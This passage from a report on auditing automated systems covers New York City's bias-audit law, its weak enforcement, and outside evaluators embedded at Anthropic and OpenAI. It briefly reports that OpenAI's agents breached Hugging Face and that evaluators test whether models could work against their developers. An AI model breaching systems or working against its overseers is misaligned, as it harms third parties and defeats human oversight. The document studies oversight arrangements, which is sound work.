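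The audit calculates an impact ratio for each sex and racial or ethnic group, and for combinations of them. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 0.40 / 0.50, or 0.80. For tools that give scores, the audit uses the share of each group that scores above the median. This measure may be of little use for an employer that interviews only the top 10%, since two groups can have equal shares above the median but very different shares in the top 10%.

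The audits have no pass mark. National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* notes that, under New York City's guidance, employers don't have to act on the results. Keeping a tool with poor results can still be risky, because a state law signed in December 2025 expressly allows discrimination claims based on a practice's effects, without proof of intent.

#### What researchers found in the audits

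Wright and colleagues found only 13 different audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. They called this "null compliance" because an outsider can't tell whether an employer without a published audit is breaking the law or has decided that the law doesn't cover its software.

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching for every audit published by early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, which covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. Some employers had replaced the previous year's audit with a new one at the same web address.

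The audits reviewed had serious weaknesses. Three quarters of the reports used data from real candidates, and 16% used test data. In one case, the test data were scores from a random number generator, so the results had no connection to how the tool treated anyone.

Real data can also mislead, because the law lets an auditor pool data from several employers that use the same tool. Suppose a large employer's software selects 500 of 1,000 men and 500 of 1,000 women, while a small employer's selects 50 of 100 men and 25 of 100 women. The small employer's own impact ratio is 0.50, but the pooled ratio is 0.95, and both employers can publish the pooled figure.

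In 83% of the audits, race or sex was missing for some candidates, which could change the impact ratios. Suppose that 50 more people of unknown sex applied in the example with 100 men and 100 women. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 40/150 and their ratio would fall to 0.53. If it selected them all, the ratio would be 1.20. Gerchick and colleagues calculated similar limits for the published audits and found that 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that this assumption is extreme. When they assumed that the missing candidates had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure was 28%.

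Even as published, 53% of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. The paper recommends that the city keep all audits in one public place, in a standard format, and that employers preserve the old ones.

#### The State Comptroller's review

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the first two years of Local Law 144 enforcement by New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. The Comptroller called the enforcement ineffective. The department relied mainly on complaints, but when the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline, 75% of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller to the hotline was told to complain to the employer that was allegedly breaking the law.

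The department found one problem in 32 companies' published audits. The Comptroller's staff examined the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems. DLA Piper reports that the department had neither followed its own enforcement workbook nor consulted the city's technology office. The difference suggests that the department's checks were superficial, although the 17 are not confirmed violations.

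The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it had limited resources. It agreed to adopt 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to study why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding violations that no one has complained about. Timko and Schmidt published their account on the blog of DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and so benefits if employers expect stricter enforcement.

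Enforcement may become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026) reports that the department has a new commissioner and a new division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists. These specialists could examine audits more thoroughly, but employers would still be the first to judge whether the law covers their software.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

Developers of the largest language models have recently begun giving outside evaluators access to their offices and internal systems. These evaluators mainly study whether a model could cause serious harm or work against its developer, so their reports wouldn't show whether a lender's use of the model is fair. The arrangements are still useful examples of what an auditor can negotiate.

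Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had received employee-like access. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. The table compares the two arrangements whose published terms are the most detailed. The Anthropic column draws on Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* and Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. The OpenAI column draws on Apollo Research's terms as reported in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

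| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have | Models, data and records selected for the assessment |
| Limits on access | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | OpenAI can withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
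| Staff | Anthropic encourages employees to share information | OpenAI selects the employees |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Right to object | METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing the content | Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions |

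Apollo also can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI against an employee's mistake or a misunderstanding, but gives the company some control over evidence that may be available only from employees. Apollo can at least report that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

METR's terms at Anthropic are not typical of outside reviews at Anthropic or OpenAI. Anthropic plans three levels of access. SecureBio, which is reviewing the biological and chemical weapons chapter of a risk report, has the lowest level and needs approval to publish. At OpenAI, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's internal alignment tests. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire's work is primarily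 for OpenAI's own researchers, which makes it closer to consulting than to an audit.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access in September. thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of that promise. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, objects that the company has the final say on much of what the assessors can investigate.

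Time and staff limit these audits as much as access does. After OpenAI's agents breached the AI company Hugging Face in July, three outside researchers spent a total of six days on site investigating. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. A security specialist quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* argues that six people can't audit a leading AI company.

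### Independence, confidentiality and payment

In the simplest arrangement, the audited company chooses and pays its auditor. The company that creates the risk then bears the cost, and a contract can give the auditor access that an outsider would struggle to get. But an auditor that hopes for more work has a reason to avoid offending its client. Critics cited in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* compare this with conflicts of interest in accounting and would prefer government regulation.

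Anthropic works with both paid and unpaid outside evaluators. METR takes no money from AI companies and relies on donations and public bodies, while Anthropic pays Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity. Anthropic also says that evaluators should not depend financially on the company they evaluate, which is hard to reconcile with paying one. The company has acknowledged this problem. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic considers pooled or government funding better.

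Public funding doesn't guarantee a good audit either. New York's department had no commercial reason to overlook problems, yet it found only one problem where the Comptroller found 17. An organisation funded by donations doesn't depend on the company it audits, but it may not be able to audit thousands of lenders.

Who selects the auditor may matter as much as who pays. Lenders could pay a fee to a regulator, which would assign auditors from an approved list and decide whether to keep them. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum suggests that regulators could accredit auditors, but warns that the benefits of any new requirement have to justify its cost to firms. Checking 300 decisions at half an hour each takes 150 hours, which might be a noticeable burden for a small lender but hardly for a large bank. A regulator could require full audits less often for small lenders, and more often after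 a complaint or a major software change.

Companies have reason to keep some details confidential, because they would help competitors or attackers. But a finding may depend on those same details, and readers can't check it without them. One compromise is to let the auditor see everything relevant and publish the conclusions with a note of what readers can't verify. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines an Anthropic risk report, takes this approach. The reviewers saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions. They tried to mark each conclusion that relied on non-public evidence.

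Even a good audit can fail to bring about change. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum heard that organisations sometimes do too little after an audit, particularly when the people affected have no means of redress. If an audit finds faults in a lender's system, for example, a regulator could set a deadline for correcting each one and require the lender to contact the affected applicants.
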